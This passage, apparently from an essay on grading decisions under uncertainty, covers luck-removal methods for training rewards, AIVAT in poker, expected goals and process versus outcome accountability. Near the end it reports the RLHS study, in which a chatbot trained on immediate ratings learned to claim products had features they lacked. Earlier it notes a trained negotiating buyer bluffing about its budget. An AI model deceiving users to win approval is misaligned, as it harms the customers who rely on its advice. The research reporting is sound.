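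Developers should include training cases in which no good deal exists and report the results on those separately. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing negotiators, because agreement is a success when a good deal exists and a failure when none does. Training against several kinds of opponent makes it harder for a model to profit from one opponent's weakness, but it makes the reward less steady than training against a single fixed opponent.

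A developer can also replace the opponent with a program whose rules are fully known, as Zhang and colleagues did. The developer can then calculate the best strategy for a negotiator who doesn't know the other side's limit, and measure how far a model falls short of it. Two further tests show where the shortfall comes from. In the first, the model receives the correct probabilities for the other side's hidden traits, such as its limit, given the offers and messages so far. Any improvement shows how much the model had lost through poor inference. In the second, the model is told the hidden traits themselves. Any further improvement shows how much it had lost through uncertainty it could not have resolved, and the remaining shortfall is due to poor bargaining. The standard is only as realistic as the program, which may behave quite unlike a person.

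Finally, the reward can include or ignore the other side's gain. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained their two largest sellers at the original rate, the buyers lost about nine-tenths of what the sellers gained. In the cologne negotiation, the trained buyer told the seller that it could go no higher than $30, although it had another $26 in its budget. A reward based only on price reinforces that bluff. A client who will need the same supplier next year may prefer a reward that also counts the supplier's gain, or a separate penalty for false statements.

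## Taking luck out of the grade

Dividing a negotiator's gain by the total available gain removes the luck of meeting a rich bidder but leaves other luck in the reward. Three broader methods also start from the result. A grader can repeat the decision and average the results, which requires a way to rerun events. A grader can also give all contestants the same luck, which requires control over the chance events, or estimate how much luck contributed and subtract it, which requires knowing the odds of those events.

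### Repeating the decision

In the running example, a grader with a simulator can keep the recommendation to hold out unchanged and rerun only what happens afterwards. Each run gives 12 or 0. The average of 100 runs will usually fall within about 1.2 of the true average, 4.8. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and the average of 2,500 runs will usually fall within about 0.24.

Rerunning the adviser as well measures the adviser's habits rather than the value of one recommendation. For example, an adviser who recommends each option half the time averages 5.4, even though neither recommendation has that value.

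A developer who wants to grade an adviser's habits has to decide how to divide a fixed number of runs between new cases and repeats of old ones. If the agent attempts *n* cases *T* times each, the variance of its average score is

σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between cases, because some are harder, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same case. Repeats reduce only the second term, while new cases reduce both. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, work through a budget of 400 runs in which the variance between cases is five times that between runs. A hundred cases with four runs each then give a standard error 68% lower than ten cases with forty runs each.

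They also ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question in two sets of research tasks. On the hardest level of one set, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly, and about 70% of the variation in its scores came from differences between runs of the same question. Some of that variation is luck in the environment, such as a slow website, and some is the agent's inconsistency. Averaging the runs removes both without separating them.

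If the simulator is wrong, more runs only bring the average closer to the wrong value, as with the simulated bidders who came back too often. A grader who doubts the simulator can rerun it under several assumptions. If the plausible range for the chance of success includes the break-even point of 50%, the simulation can't determine the grade.

### Giving everyone the same luck

In duplicate bridge, players at different tables play the same deals, and each pair's score depends on how it did against other pairs who held the same cards. A pair with bad cards can still win by losing less than the others did. Softmax applies this to poker between language models by dealing each shuffled deck twice and rotating the players' seats the second time. The luck of the deal cancels out across the two hands, but luck in the players' own choices remains.

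Suppose one negotiator sells for 9 to the rich bidder of the previous section and 7 to the poor one, and a weaker negotiator gets 8.5 and 6.5. If each meets a bidder at random, the weaker one gets the higher price a quarter of the time. If both meet the same bidder, the stronger one always gets 0.5 more.

GRPO compares runs of the same prompt with one another, but those runs can meet different tool failures or grading errors. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) uses *paired* runs, which share them. The simulator ties each random tool fault to a particular tool, record and attempt, so two runs that look up the same order for the first time get the same random draw, even if they did different things beforehand. One run can still fail where the other succeeds, for example if an earlier call triggered a rate limit that is still active.

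The benefit depends on the *luck share*, the fraction of the variation in reward that chance events in the environment explain. If ω stands for those events and R for the reward, then

luck share = Var(E[R | ω]) / Var(R)

Each set of events has an average reward, taken over everything the model might do under that set, and the numerator is the variance of those averages. To measure it, Sakib ran each of 16 tasks under eight sets of events, eight times per set. If the average rewards differ between sets by more than the variation within sets would produce, the events explain part of the reward.

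A model that recommends each option half the time earns an average reward of (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 if the better offer is coming and (6 + 0) / 2 = 3 if it isn't. The variance of those two averages is 0.4 × 0.6 × 6² = 8.64. The total variance of the reward is 17.64, so the luck share is 8.64 / 17.64, or about 49%.

Each run's reward contains a part due to the events and a part due to everything else. If two runs share the same events, the first part is the same in both, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it. This reduces the variance of the difference by the luck share, here from 35.3 to 18.

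Sakib points out that giving runs the same luck doesn't completely isolate skill, because the same event can affect different choices differently. Any two runs that hold out now tie, as they should. But in 40% of cases, a run that holds out still beats one that accepts, because only the run that holds out is exposed to luck.

### Fairer comparisons, noisier training

Sharing luck between runs can make the comparison between two runs less noisy but the training update noisier. For a group in which two runs accept and two hold out, the table gives the average score of the two that hold out, after subtracting the group's average reward.

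| | Score −3 | Score 0 | Score +3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate luck | 36% | 48% | 16% | −0.6 | 4.3 |
| Shared luck | 60% | never | 40% | −0.6 | 8.6 |

Sharing luck between two gambles doubles the variance of the update, because they succeed or fail together. With separate luck, one often succeeds while the other fails, and their effects on the update cancel. The average update is the same either way, so training still moves in the right direction.

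Sakib's own counterexample uses a model that picks a right or a wrong answer with equal probability, in groups of eight runs. The grader mistakenly fails 10% of right answers. When the runs in a group share those mistakes, the variance of the difference between two rewards falls by 9%, but the variance of the update becomes 2.2 times as large. A shared mistake removes everything the model could have learned from the group, whereas separate mistakes remove only a little from each group.

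Sharing grading mistakes across runs can also help. If all eight runs are right, separate mistakes create a false difference in 57% of groups, and training then discourages a correct run. Shared mistakes never do this, because either all eight pass or all eight fail. Sakib derives an exact condition for this kind of grading error. Sharing helps if the update from an error-free group is small compared with how much the successful runs' update directions differ. In a model with one weight, successful runs all push the same way, so sharing hurts, but in a large model they can push in many different directions.

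Dividing by the group's standard deviation becomes more dangerous when runs share their luck, so that all the gambles in a group succeed or fail together. In the version of the running example where success brings 20, holding out is the right advice. After the division, the runs that hold out score +1 when the offer comes and −1 when it doesn't, which averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training moves toward accepting. Larger groups reduced this error when each run had its own luck, but they can't when the luck is shared.

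### A trial with a tool-using agent

Sakib trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to handle customer requests such as refunds and cancellations in a simulated back office. In one condition, a quarter of eligible tool calls went wrong. In another, the tools worked but the grader marked 10% of correct results as failures. In each condition, Sakib trained three models with shared luck and three with separate luck, using 19,200 runs per model. Training always included the division by the standard deviation.

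Before most of the training, Sakib registered a criterion for deciding whether shared luck made learning faster. The success rate, averaged over six checks during training, had to be at least 3 percentage points higher with shared luck, and higher in each of the three matched pairs of models.

| | Tool faults | Grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average success during training, shared minus separate | +3.7 points | +0.3 points |
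| 95% interval | −0.4 to +7.8 | −2.9 to +3.3 |
| Higher in all three pairs? | No | No |
| Final success, shared luck | 66.8% | 89.4% |
| Final success, separate luck | 61.8% | 88.0% |

Both conditions missed the criterion. Under tool faults, final success was 5.1 points higher with shared luck. The gain ranged from 1.0 to 10.2 points across the three pairs, which are too few to establish how much of it would recur.

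At the start, the luck share under tool faults was between 33% and 38%, so there was plenty of luck to remove. Sakib also measured the updates directly at eight points in training. Before the division, sharing luck reduced their variance by 40% to 63% for tool faults and 21% to 30% for grading errors. Learning did not clearly speed up, possibly because more than half of the groups with shared tool faults earned identical rewards, which taught the model nothing, compared with about 13% of the other groups.

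Giving every contestant the same luck requires a simulator or some other way to control chance events, and it shows only how contestants compare with each other. If the simulated luck is unrealistic, the comparison is fair to the contestants but may favour the wrong one. For example, if the simulator produces better offers too often, an adviser who always holds out will win.

### Subtracting luck from a poker score

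Separating skill from luck in poker takes a very large number of hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, yet after 80,000 hands over seven days it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

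AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, adjusts each hand's result for luck. In its simplest form, it works as follows.

1. Before play, the evaluator fixes an estimate of how much each possible position is worth.
2. At each chance event, the evaluator averages these estimates over everything that could have happened, weighted by the known odds.
3. The evaluator subtracts the estimate for what did happen. The difference is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck.
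4. The evaluator adds all these corrections to the result.

In the running example, the only chance event is whether the better offer comes. If the estimates are 12 for success and 0 for failure, their probability-weighted average is 4.8. After a success, the correction is 4.8 − 12 = −7.2, and the adjusted result is 12 − 7.2 = 4.8. After a failure, the correction is 4.8, so the adjusted result is also 4.8.

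If the odds are right, each correction averages zero even when the estimates are wrong, so the adjusted result is correct on average. Wrong odds do much more harm than wrong estimates.

| Odds used | Estimates for success and failure | Adjusted result after success | After failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (true) | 12 and 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 40% (true) | 10 and 1 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
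| 40% (true) | 0 and 12 | 19.2 | −4.8 | 4.8 |
| 55% (wrong) | 12 and 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Rough estimates still shrink the gap between a lucky and an unlucky result from 12 to 3. Estimates that rank success below failure double the original gap to 24. With the wrong odds, the adjusted result is 1.8 too high, which makes holding out look better than the offer. That result is the same every time, so it looks perfectly precise despite the error.

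AIVAT removes two more kinds of luck in poker. Good players randomise their choices, and an evaluator who knows a player's probabilities can treat those choices like chance events. The evaluator can also average over the private cards that player might have held, because the opponent can't see them and would have acted the same way whatever they were.

Correcting for a player's own choices is useful for comparing players but not for grading a decision. With that correction, an adviser that recommends each option half the time would get an adjusted result of 5.4 in every run, whichever option it recommended, so training would have nothing to reinforce. A reward should therefore correct for chance and the other side's choices, but not for the adviser's own choices.

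Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between computer programs. It reduced the standard deviation by 68%, which gives the same precision with about a tenth of the hands. An older method that corrects only for the cards reduced it by 18%.

### What luck had hidden about AI players

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports how language models did when each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. The table gives their winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 against their usual opponents.

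| Model | Chips won | Adjusted for luck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |

GPT-5.4 beat GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman opponent, by a wide margin in chips, and GPT-5.3 did far worse. After the adjustment for luck, both models lose, and their scores are too close to rank. For GPT-5.4, averaging over the cards that GTO Wizard AI might have held lowers the score from 29.1 to 5.5. Lucky cards account for another 9.6 and lucky choices by GTO Wizard AI for 13.8, which leaves −17.8.

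Adjusted scores also make it possible to measure smaller improvements. Using the same benchmark, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that giving GPT-5.5 relevant advice written by poker experts reduced its losses from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. For two of the models above, luck made the chip results differ from the adjusted scores by several times as much as this improvement.

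The saving can exceed the tenfold reduction that Burch and colleagues measured. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) analysed 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model set-ups. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Measuring a player's average winnings to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without it. But that figure relies on an approximation that suits long matches. In resampling tests on the adjusted scores, intervals meant to miss the true value at most 5% of the time missed it about 12% of the time. Under a stricter method, which also allows for the largest possible swing in a hand, measuring without AIVAT took only 1.4 times as many hands.

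### Choosing the correction after seeing the result

AIVAT is correct on average only if the evaluator fixes the estimates before seeing the hands they will adjust. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals and chose estimates that made the adjusted results of those hands as consistent as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By choosing different estimates, they could also make any given player appear to have won or to have lost.

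Li and colleagues allow the estimates to improve during a match, as long as each hand affects only the corrections for later hands. A reviewer who decides after a failed negotiation which events count as bad luck breaks an informal version of this rule. With enough freedom to choose, the reviewer can excuse or blame any adviser.

The Pluribus hands also show that luck is much easier to remove when the player's strategy is known. Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. Its developers, who knew its strategy, used AIVAT to correct this to a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm did not have the strategy and could correct only for the cards. An established way of setting the estimates lowered the standard error only to 85, and a different way, trained on fewer hands, raised it to 99. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates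 lowered the 99 to 75, but risked a small systematic error.

### Expected goals in football

Football has few goals, so a lucky shot can decide a match. *Expected goals* replace each shot's result with the probability that an average player would score from it. Analysts estimate this probability from thousands of earlier shots, using details such as distance, angle and the type of pass (van Ours, 2026, *Dust in the Wind*). In AIVAT's terms, a shot with a 10% chance of scoring gets a correction of 0.1 − 1 after a goal and 0.1 − 0 after a miss, so the adjusted result is always 0.1.

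Van Ours converts expected goals into expected points by treating each team's goals as random draws from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. Suppose a team creates chances worth 1.8 goals, allows chances worth 0.9, and loses 1–0. It would win about 59% of such matches and draw 23%. A win earns three points and a draw earns one, so although the team received no points, its expected points are 3 × 0.59 + 0.23, or about 2.0.

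Brechot and Flepp (2018), in *Dealing with randomness in match outcomes*, found that expected goals predicted teams' future performance more accurately than recent match results did. Flepp and Franck (2021), in *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, used expected goals to separate managers dismissed after poor play from those dismissed after bad luck. Replacing a manager after poor play improved later performance compared with similar teams that kept theirs, but replacing one after bad luck did not. This is good evidence that expected goals contain information about managers that match results don't, since the two groups could not have been separated by results alone.

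Newer evidence is less favourable to dismissals in general. Van Ours studied 31 managerial replacements over seven seasons of top-level Dutch football and compared them with seasons in which the same club did equally badly but kept its manager. Results improved by similar amounts in both cases. In the same data, neither recent points nor recent expected points improved match predictions beyond the bookmakers' odds. Expected goals are a better measure than the score, but they can add nothing to a prediction that already uses other evidence about a team.

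A shot's odds are also less certain than poker odds, which follow from the deck. They are estimated for an average player, so any lasting skill at finishing counts as luck. A manager who trains strikers to shoot better gets no credit for the extra goals. *Leicester's Tale* (2026) tested expected goals on the 2015/16 English season, which Leicester City unexpectedly won. Simulations from the first half of the season identified the main contenders for the top four places and the teams in danger of relegation. They predicted rare outcomes less well, and these may depend on persistently good finishing or good defensive organisation.

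Correcting for finishing skill is difficult because skill and errors in the estimated odds both make a player's goals differ from their expected goals. *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* (2024) found that where players shoot from affects how likely they are to beat their expected goals, even if they finish no better than others. Over five Premier League seasons, Paul Pogba scored 17 goals from shots worth 20.85 expected goals, a shortfall that an average finisher could easily have had by chance.

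### Decisions that happen only once

| Method | What the grader needs | If the odds or the simulator are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat and average | A way to rerun events after the decision | The average settles on the wrong value |
| Share luck | Control over chance events, and at least two contestants | The contest favours whoever suits the simulated luck |
| AIVAT | Odds of chance events, any strategies it corrects for, and estimates fixed in advance | Wrong estimates add noise, and wrong odds add a lasting error |
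| Expected goals | Records of many similar attempts | Lasting skill counts as luck, or luck as skill |

None of these methods fully applies to a treaty or a major reform. Nobody can sign the same treaty again under the same conditions to see what else might have happened. Simulated governments can negotiate it thousands of times, but there are too few real treaties to check how often the simulated governments should walk away.

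No two governments face exactly the same luck. Countries that pass similar reforms during the same recession share some of it, so comparing them is better than looking at one country alone. But they have different elections, harvests and neighbours, and a handful of countries is too few to average those differences out.

A grader can subtract luck from the result of a one-off decision if someone recorded the odds of a major chance event. Suppose a government passes a reform shortly before an election it has a 70% chance of winning. Reviewers estimate in advance that the reform will be worth 10 if the government wins and 2 if it loses, or 7.6 on average. The government loses, and its successor repeals the reform, which ends up worth 0. The adjusted result is 0 + (7.6 − 2) = 5.6. If the government had won and the reform had been worth 10, the adjusted result would have been 7.6. The correction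 reduces the gap between the two results from 10 to 2.

The correction covers only the election. Most other luck in a reform has no recorded odds, and the other side in a treaty doesn't publish its strategy. A correction that is right on average is also less reassuring for a single case than for 10,000 hands of poker, because one adjusted result can still be far from the truth.

With the right odds and estimates, a complete correction gives holding out an adjusted result of 4.8 whether or not the better offer comes. The actual outcome then doesn't affect the grade, but the grade is still only as accurate as the 40% estimate.

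## Grading the decision before its result is known

If graders corrected fully for luck, they would have only the probability estimate and the choice left to grade. When a decision happens only once, they can score both directly before anyone knows the result, so no one can leak it to them. The adviser records the basis for the recommendation in a file, and several graders score the file. When the result arrives, reviewers use it to check the file's facts and probabilities, but they do not regrade the choice because it turned out well or badly.

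### What goes into the file

The table shows what a file might contain for the running example and for a policy recommendation to build a flood barrier.

| Entry | Adviser's file | Flood barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Accept the offer, or hold out | Build now, or do nothing for ten years |
| Probabilities and their sources | 40% chance of a better offer, from 100 comparable sales | 20% chance of a flood above the banks within ten years, from river records |
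| Values | 6 for the offer, 12 or 0 for holding out, and every unit matters equally | 60 million to build, 500 million in damage from a flood |
| Reasons | Holding out averages 4.8, which is less than 6 | Expected damage of 100 million exceeds the cost |
| Unknowns | Whether a rival bidder has the money | Whether building upstream will raise the river |

If the barrier would prevent all the damage, building it is the right choice because it saves, on average, 40 million more than it costs. But there is an 80% chance that no such flood comes and the barrier looks like a waste of money. Anyone who reviews the decision ten years later can still see the 20% risk in the file.

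People in policy debates seldom agree on a single probability, so the adviser should also record the break-even chance, the risk above which the barrier is worth building. Here it is 60 / 500, or 12%. Two graders who put the risk at 15% and 30% would both conclude that the barrier is worth building.

US intelligence agencies have set similar standards for their analysts. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses a 2007 directive that asks analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives where appropriate. The directive also asks for accuracy, but acknowledges that this is sometimes hard to establish.

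Somebody other than the adviser should keep a dated copy of the file, so that nobody can improve the reasons afterwards. Graders should not know who wrote the file, and should hand in their marks before discussing them.

### A completed grading sheet

Suppose a second adviser sees the same 100 comparable sales, 40 of which brought a better offer. This adviser raises the estimate to 55% because "the market feels strong" and recommends holding out. A grader might fill in the sheet as follows.

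| Question | Marks | Grader's note |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file list the client's options? | 2 of 2 | Both are there |
| Do the probabilities fit the evidence? | 1 of 3 | The sales support 40%, and a feeling is weak evidence for 55% |
| Does it state what each result is worth to this client? | 2 of 2 | The client confirmed the values in writing |
| Does the advice follow from the adviser's own figures? | 1 of 1 | 0.55 × 12 = 6.6, which is more than 6 |
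| How much does the advice cost the client, by the grader's estimate? | 0 of 2 | Holding out is worth 4.8, a fifth less than the offer |
| Total | 6 of 10 | |

On the last question, the best option earns 2 marks, an option worth up to 10% less earns 1, and anything worse earns 0. An adviser who wrote 45% would lose a mark for the probability. They would still recommend accepting, because 0.45 × 12 is only 5.4, so they would keep both marks on the last question. The first adviser, who wrote 40% and recommended accepting, gets 10 marks.

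These weights are a matter of judgment. A client who cares only about the recommendation can use the last line alone. That line is also the safest basis for an AI model's reward. It depends on the recommendation and the grader's own estimates, so polished reasons can raise its score only by changing those estimates.

### Opening the result

Suppose the client follows the second adviser, holds out and gets 12. The grade remains 6. Reviewers check whether the facts in the file were true when the adviser wrote it, and they enter "55%, happened" in a log of forecasts.

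Reviewers may find that the adviser overlooked an email in which a rival bidder promised to make an offer. That is a reason to change the grade, since the email was available at the time. A grader who still doesn't know the result should decide how much the oversight matters. Reviewers should search for such errors as thoroughly after good results as after bad ones, because otherwise they will mostly discover the mistakes of unlucky advisers.

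One entry in the log is weak evidence of how well the adviser forecasts. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecast of 55% scores 0.405 if the better offer comes and the correct forecast of 40% scores 0.72. The worse forecast therefore scores better 40% of the time. The correct forecast does better on average, 0.48 against 0.525, but it would take about 115 independent forecasts like this one for correct forecasting to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

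Advisers can fill the log faster by forecasting smaller events along the way, such as whether a rival bidder will ask for the accounts by March. Forecasting tournaments do this for politics by asking many people for probabilities on questions with clear answers. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) proposes using them to hold participants in policy disputes accountable for their predictions.

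Tetlock and Mellers list several reasons policy forecasts are hard to score. For each problem, the right-hand column lists a suggested entry in the file that would reduce it.

| Problem | Entry to make beforehand |
|---|---|
| People act on a warning and prevent the event, as may have happened with the year-2000 computer bug | One probability if they act and another if they do not |
| The government chooses a different policy from the one the forecast assumed | The condition, and an agreement not to score the forecast if it fails |
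| The deadline is arbitrary, as for someone who expected in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five | Probabilities for several dates |
| An outside shock makes a sound analysis look wrong | The main possible shocks and their odds |
| A forecaster exaggerates a threat because missing it would be worse than a false alarm | Probabilities and costs on separate lines |

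Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that rival political camps need to agree on how to measure performance. Otherwise, each camp can dismiss an unwelcome score as political.

### Judging how people decide or what they achieve

Psychologists have studied the closely related choice of what to hold people responsible for. People under *process accountability* expect to answer for how they decide, while those under *outcome accountability* expect to answer for what they achieve.

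*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock to report that laboratory experiments have tended to favour process accountability. People who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep spending on a failing course of action. One proposed reason is that they felt safe as long as they could defend their procedure, whereas pressure for results made people think more rigidly.

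Patil, Vieider and Tetlock doubt that these benefits carry over to real organisations. The participants usually did not know what their evaluators regarded as a good process, so they had to anticipate any question a critic might ask. Employees usually know which procedure their evaluators approve of, and can satisfy them by following it even when it is poor.

The type of task also matters. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability consistently improved judgment in relatively simple tasks but not in more complex ones. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, had people learn to make predictions from several uncertain cues. People held accountable for their process stuck too closely to the rules, while those held accountable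 for outcomes strayed too far from them. Group norms could reduce either error.

The largest of these experiments resembles policy advice more closely. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to one of three kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. The 137 questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory and whether Ebola would reach the European Union. Everyone received the same forecasting training.

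The outcome group was accountable only for its accuracy. The process group received a monthly score, half of it based on activity, such as how often forecasters updated their forecasts and how many links they included. For the other half, about 11 other trained forecasters rated each set of written reasons without seeing the author's name or probability estimate. A hybrid group was accountable equally for process and accuracy.

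| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often its reasons led a reader to update a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a 59% probability would score 0.330, and one who always gave it 63% would score 0.277. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament. Among individual forecasters, the hybrid and outcome groups did not differ detectably.

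The outcome group was judged on the accuracy of its probabilities over many questions, not on whether a policy succeeded. The score rewarded honest forecasts and let luck average out. The finding therefore doesn't support judging a treaty by how it turned out, but it does support keeping a log of forecasts alongside the grading sheet. The hybrid group came closest to that combination.

A later meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), combined nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between the two kinds of accountability. Outcome accountability did better in complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and process accountability did better in simple ones, by 0.96. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and the list of studies contains apparent errors, including an experiment listed with no participants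 in one of its two groups. The direction of these effects fits the work of Chang and colleagues, which was one of the nine, but the sizes are unreliable.

Sometimes no form of accountability helps. In the studies for *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, holding people accountable generally did not improve, and sometimes worsened, their judgments on tasks that were politically charged or dominated by chance. Policy advice is often a task of both kinds.

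Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In the forms that do, people know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect, but they don't know that audience's views and feel no pressure to defend what they said earlier. Advisers should therefore know from the start that competent graders will read the file, but not who the graders are or which policy they prefer.

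### Making graders less biased

Reviewers cannot always avoid knowing the result, especially when the decision was famous. The evidence on how to reduce their bias is limited, and most of it comes from comparisons that researchers designed for other purposes.

| Approach | Size of the outcome bias without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the view that results should not count | d = 0.77 to 1.1 | d = 0.64 |
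| Rating both versions of the same case | d = 0.77 to 1.1 | d = 0.21 to 0.53 |
| Judging a decision that feels more important | 2.1 points out of 6 | 1.1 points out of 6 |
| Neutral instructions for AI models that write lessons | 11.6% of next choices wrong | 3.1% |

The first two rows use figures from Aiyer and colleagues. The estimate of 0.64 is imprecise, so the difference in the first row could be due to chance. The second row compares the replication with Baron and Hershey's original experiment, in which the same students rated both versions and often repeated their first grade. The two studies calculated d differently, so the true reduction is uncertain. But the comparison suggests that a grader who has already committed to a number will change it less after learning the result, which is a reason to write down a provisional grade first.

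The third row comes from *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, 2019), in which 46 parents rated other parents' decisions. The bias was smaller for decisions that parents regard as important, but most of that difference came from a decision not to vaccinate a child, which the parents rated so low to begin with that a bad result could hardly lower it further. Telling graders that a case is important is therefore unlikely to reduce the bias much.

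The neutral instructions in the last row come from the experiment on agents' memory described earlier. They changed how models wrote lessons, but the experiment did not test whether they would also make grades fairer.

Unlike these approaches, keeping the result from the grader removes its influence entirely. If an organisation can't find reviewers who don't know the result, it can at least have people grade new decisions as it makes them.

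### What can go wrong with a process grade

Answering a sheet of questions can become a ritual. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts may put their effort into convincing superiors that they are rigorous rather than into understanding the world. An adviser can list three options, cite ten sources and discuss every objection without any of it affecting the recommendation. But people can also game results. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses only when profits rose from the previous year. The managers shifted shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company.

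Graders should therefore use the sheet to check whether the probabilities fit the evidence, without prescribing how the adviser arrives at them. An adviser who reaches a better recommendation by an unusual method still earns the marks on the sheet's last line. Graders should also choose which forecasts enter the log, so that advisers can't improve their scores by predicting easy events.

Graders may also reward persuasive writing. In the forecasting tournament, reasons from the process group convinced readers more often than reasons from the outcome group, but readers who updated their forecasts gained about the same accuracy from either. One remedy is to have one grader estimate the probabilities from the evidence alone and another use those estimates to score the recommendation, so that neither needs to read the adviser's argument.

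A harder problem is that all the graders may be wrong in the same way. Suppose each grader's probability estimate contains two errors of about 10 percentage points each, one shared by all the graders and one independent of the others. A single estimate is then typically off by about 14 points. Averaging ten graders' estimates reduces this to about 10.5, but averaging even a thousand can't get it below 10. If all the graders believe that holding out works 55% of the time, they will all give the second adviser full marks.

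Choosing graders with different backgrounds may reduce the errors they share. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers in a simulated advertising meeting, describes how people who must justify themselves can favour their own group's way of deciding. Researchers may trust numbers, for instance, while creative staff trust empathy. A panel drawn from one profession could easily mistake its own habits for good process, and so could a panel of AI graders trained on similar data.

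Comparing forecasts with results over time can correct an error that everyone on the panel makes, which diversity can't do. For example, if events the panel gives a 55% chance happen 40% of the time, a long enough log of forecasts and results will reveal the gap. Decisions that come once in a decade produce too few results for this, so the best available substitute is a log of smaller forecasts about the same subject. However, someone who predicts next month's events well may still misjudge the next ten years.

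### When people should see the consequences first

Experimental evidence suggests that rating advice too early can do serious harm. Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of answers, and people usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared these immediate ratings with ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated consequence of following the advice.

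In their main task, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products and needs a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. A suitable purchase is worth up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable product.

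Another AI model played the customers during training. When the customers gave immediate ratings, the chatbot, a small model called Llama-2-7B, learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customer satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the actual value of the customers' choices fell to −0.71. When the customers gave ratings after a simulated purchase, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the value of their choices rose to +0.18.

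Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a similar model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each person rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy, and again once buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| The model learned from | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Later rating (1 to 5) | Value of the choice | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
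| Ratings after simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost the same, so they gave people no warning that one chatbot was misleading them.

The customers lacked information that the chatbot had, and that a grader with a complete file would also have, about whether the screen had 8K resolution. Their ratings therefore give little reason to reject grading a decision before its result is known. The simulated purchase revealed a fact that was already true when the chatbot gave its advice, and chance played almost no part. In the terms used earlier, the result was legitimate evidence of the information the adviser had. Giving raters the full table of features should remove much of the problem, although Liang and colleagues did not test this.

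The simulator does not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. When the small chatbot model also served as the simulator, the simulated outcomes were less accurate, but customers' choices after training were still worth 0.12 on average.

Luck affects the grade again when the simulated consequence depends on a chance event after the advice. If the simulator shows each client a single future, and clients are satisfied only by more than the offer of 6, their ratings will favour holding out, as the earlier reward for beating the offer did.

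The developer can avoid this by showing the rater all the possible futures together. For example, the rater could read that 40 of 100 simulated clients got 12 and 60 got nothing, for an average of 4.8. Facts already true when the advice was given, such as a hidden defect or a bidder's lack of money, can appear as they are. If the adviser could not have known such a fact, it should count toward the value of the advice only in proportion to how likely it was.

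### Testing a grader with matched results

Anyone who plans to let a grader see results can first measure how much the results affect the grades by submitting the same file with a good result, with a bad result and with none. The version without a result, which Baron and Hershey did not use, shows whether the grader gives too much credit for success or too much blame for failure.

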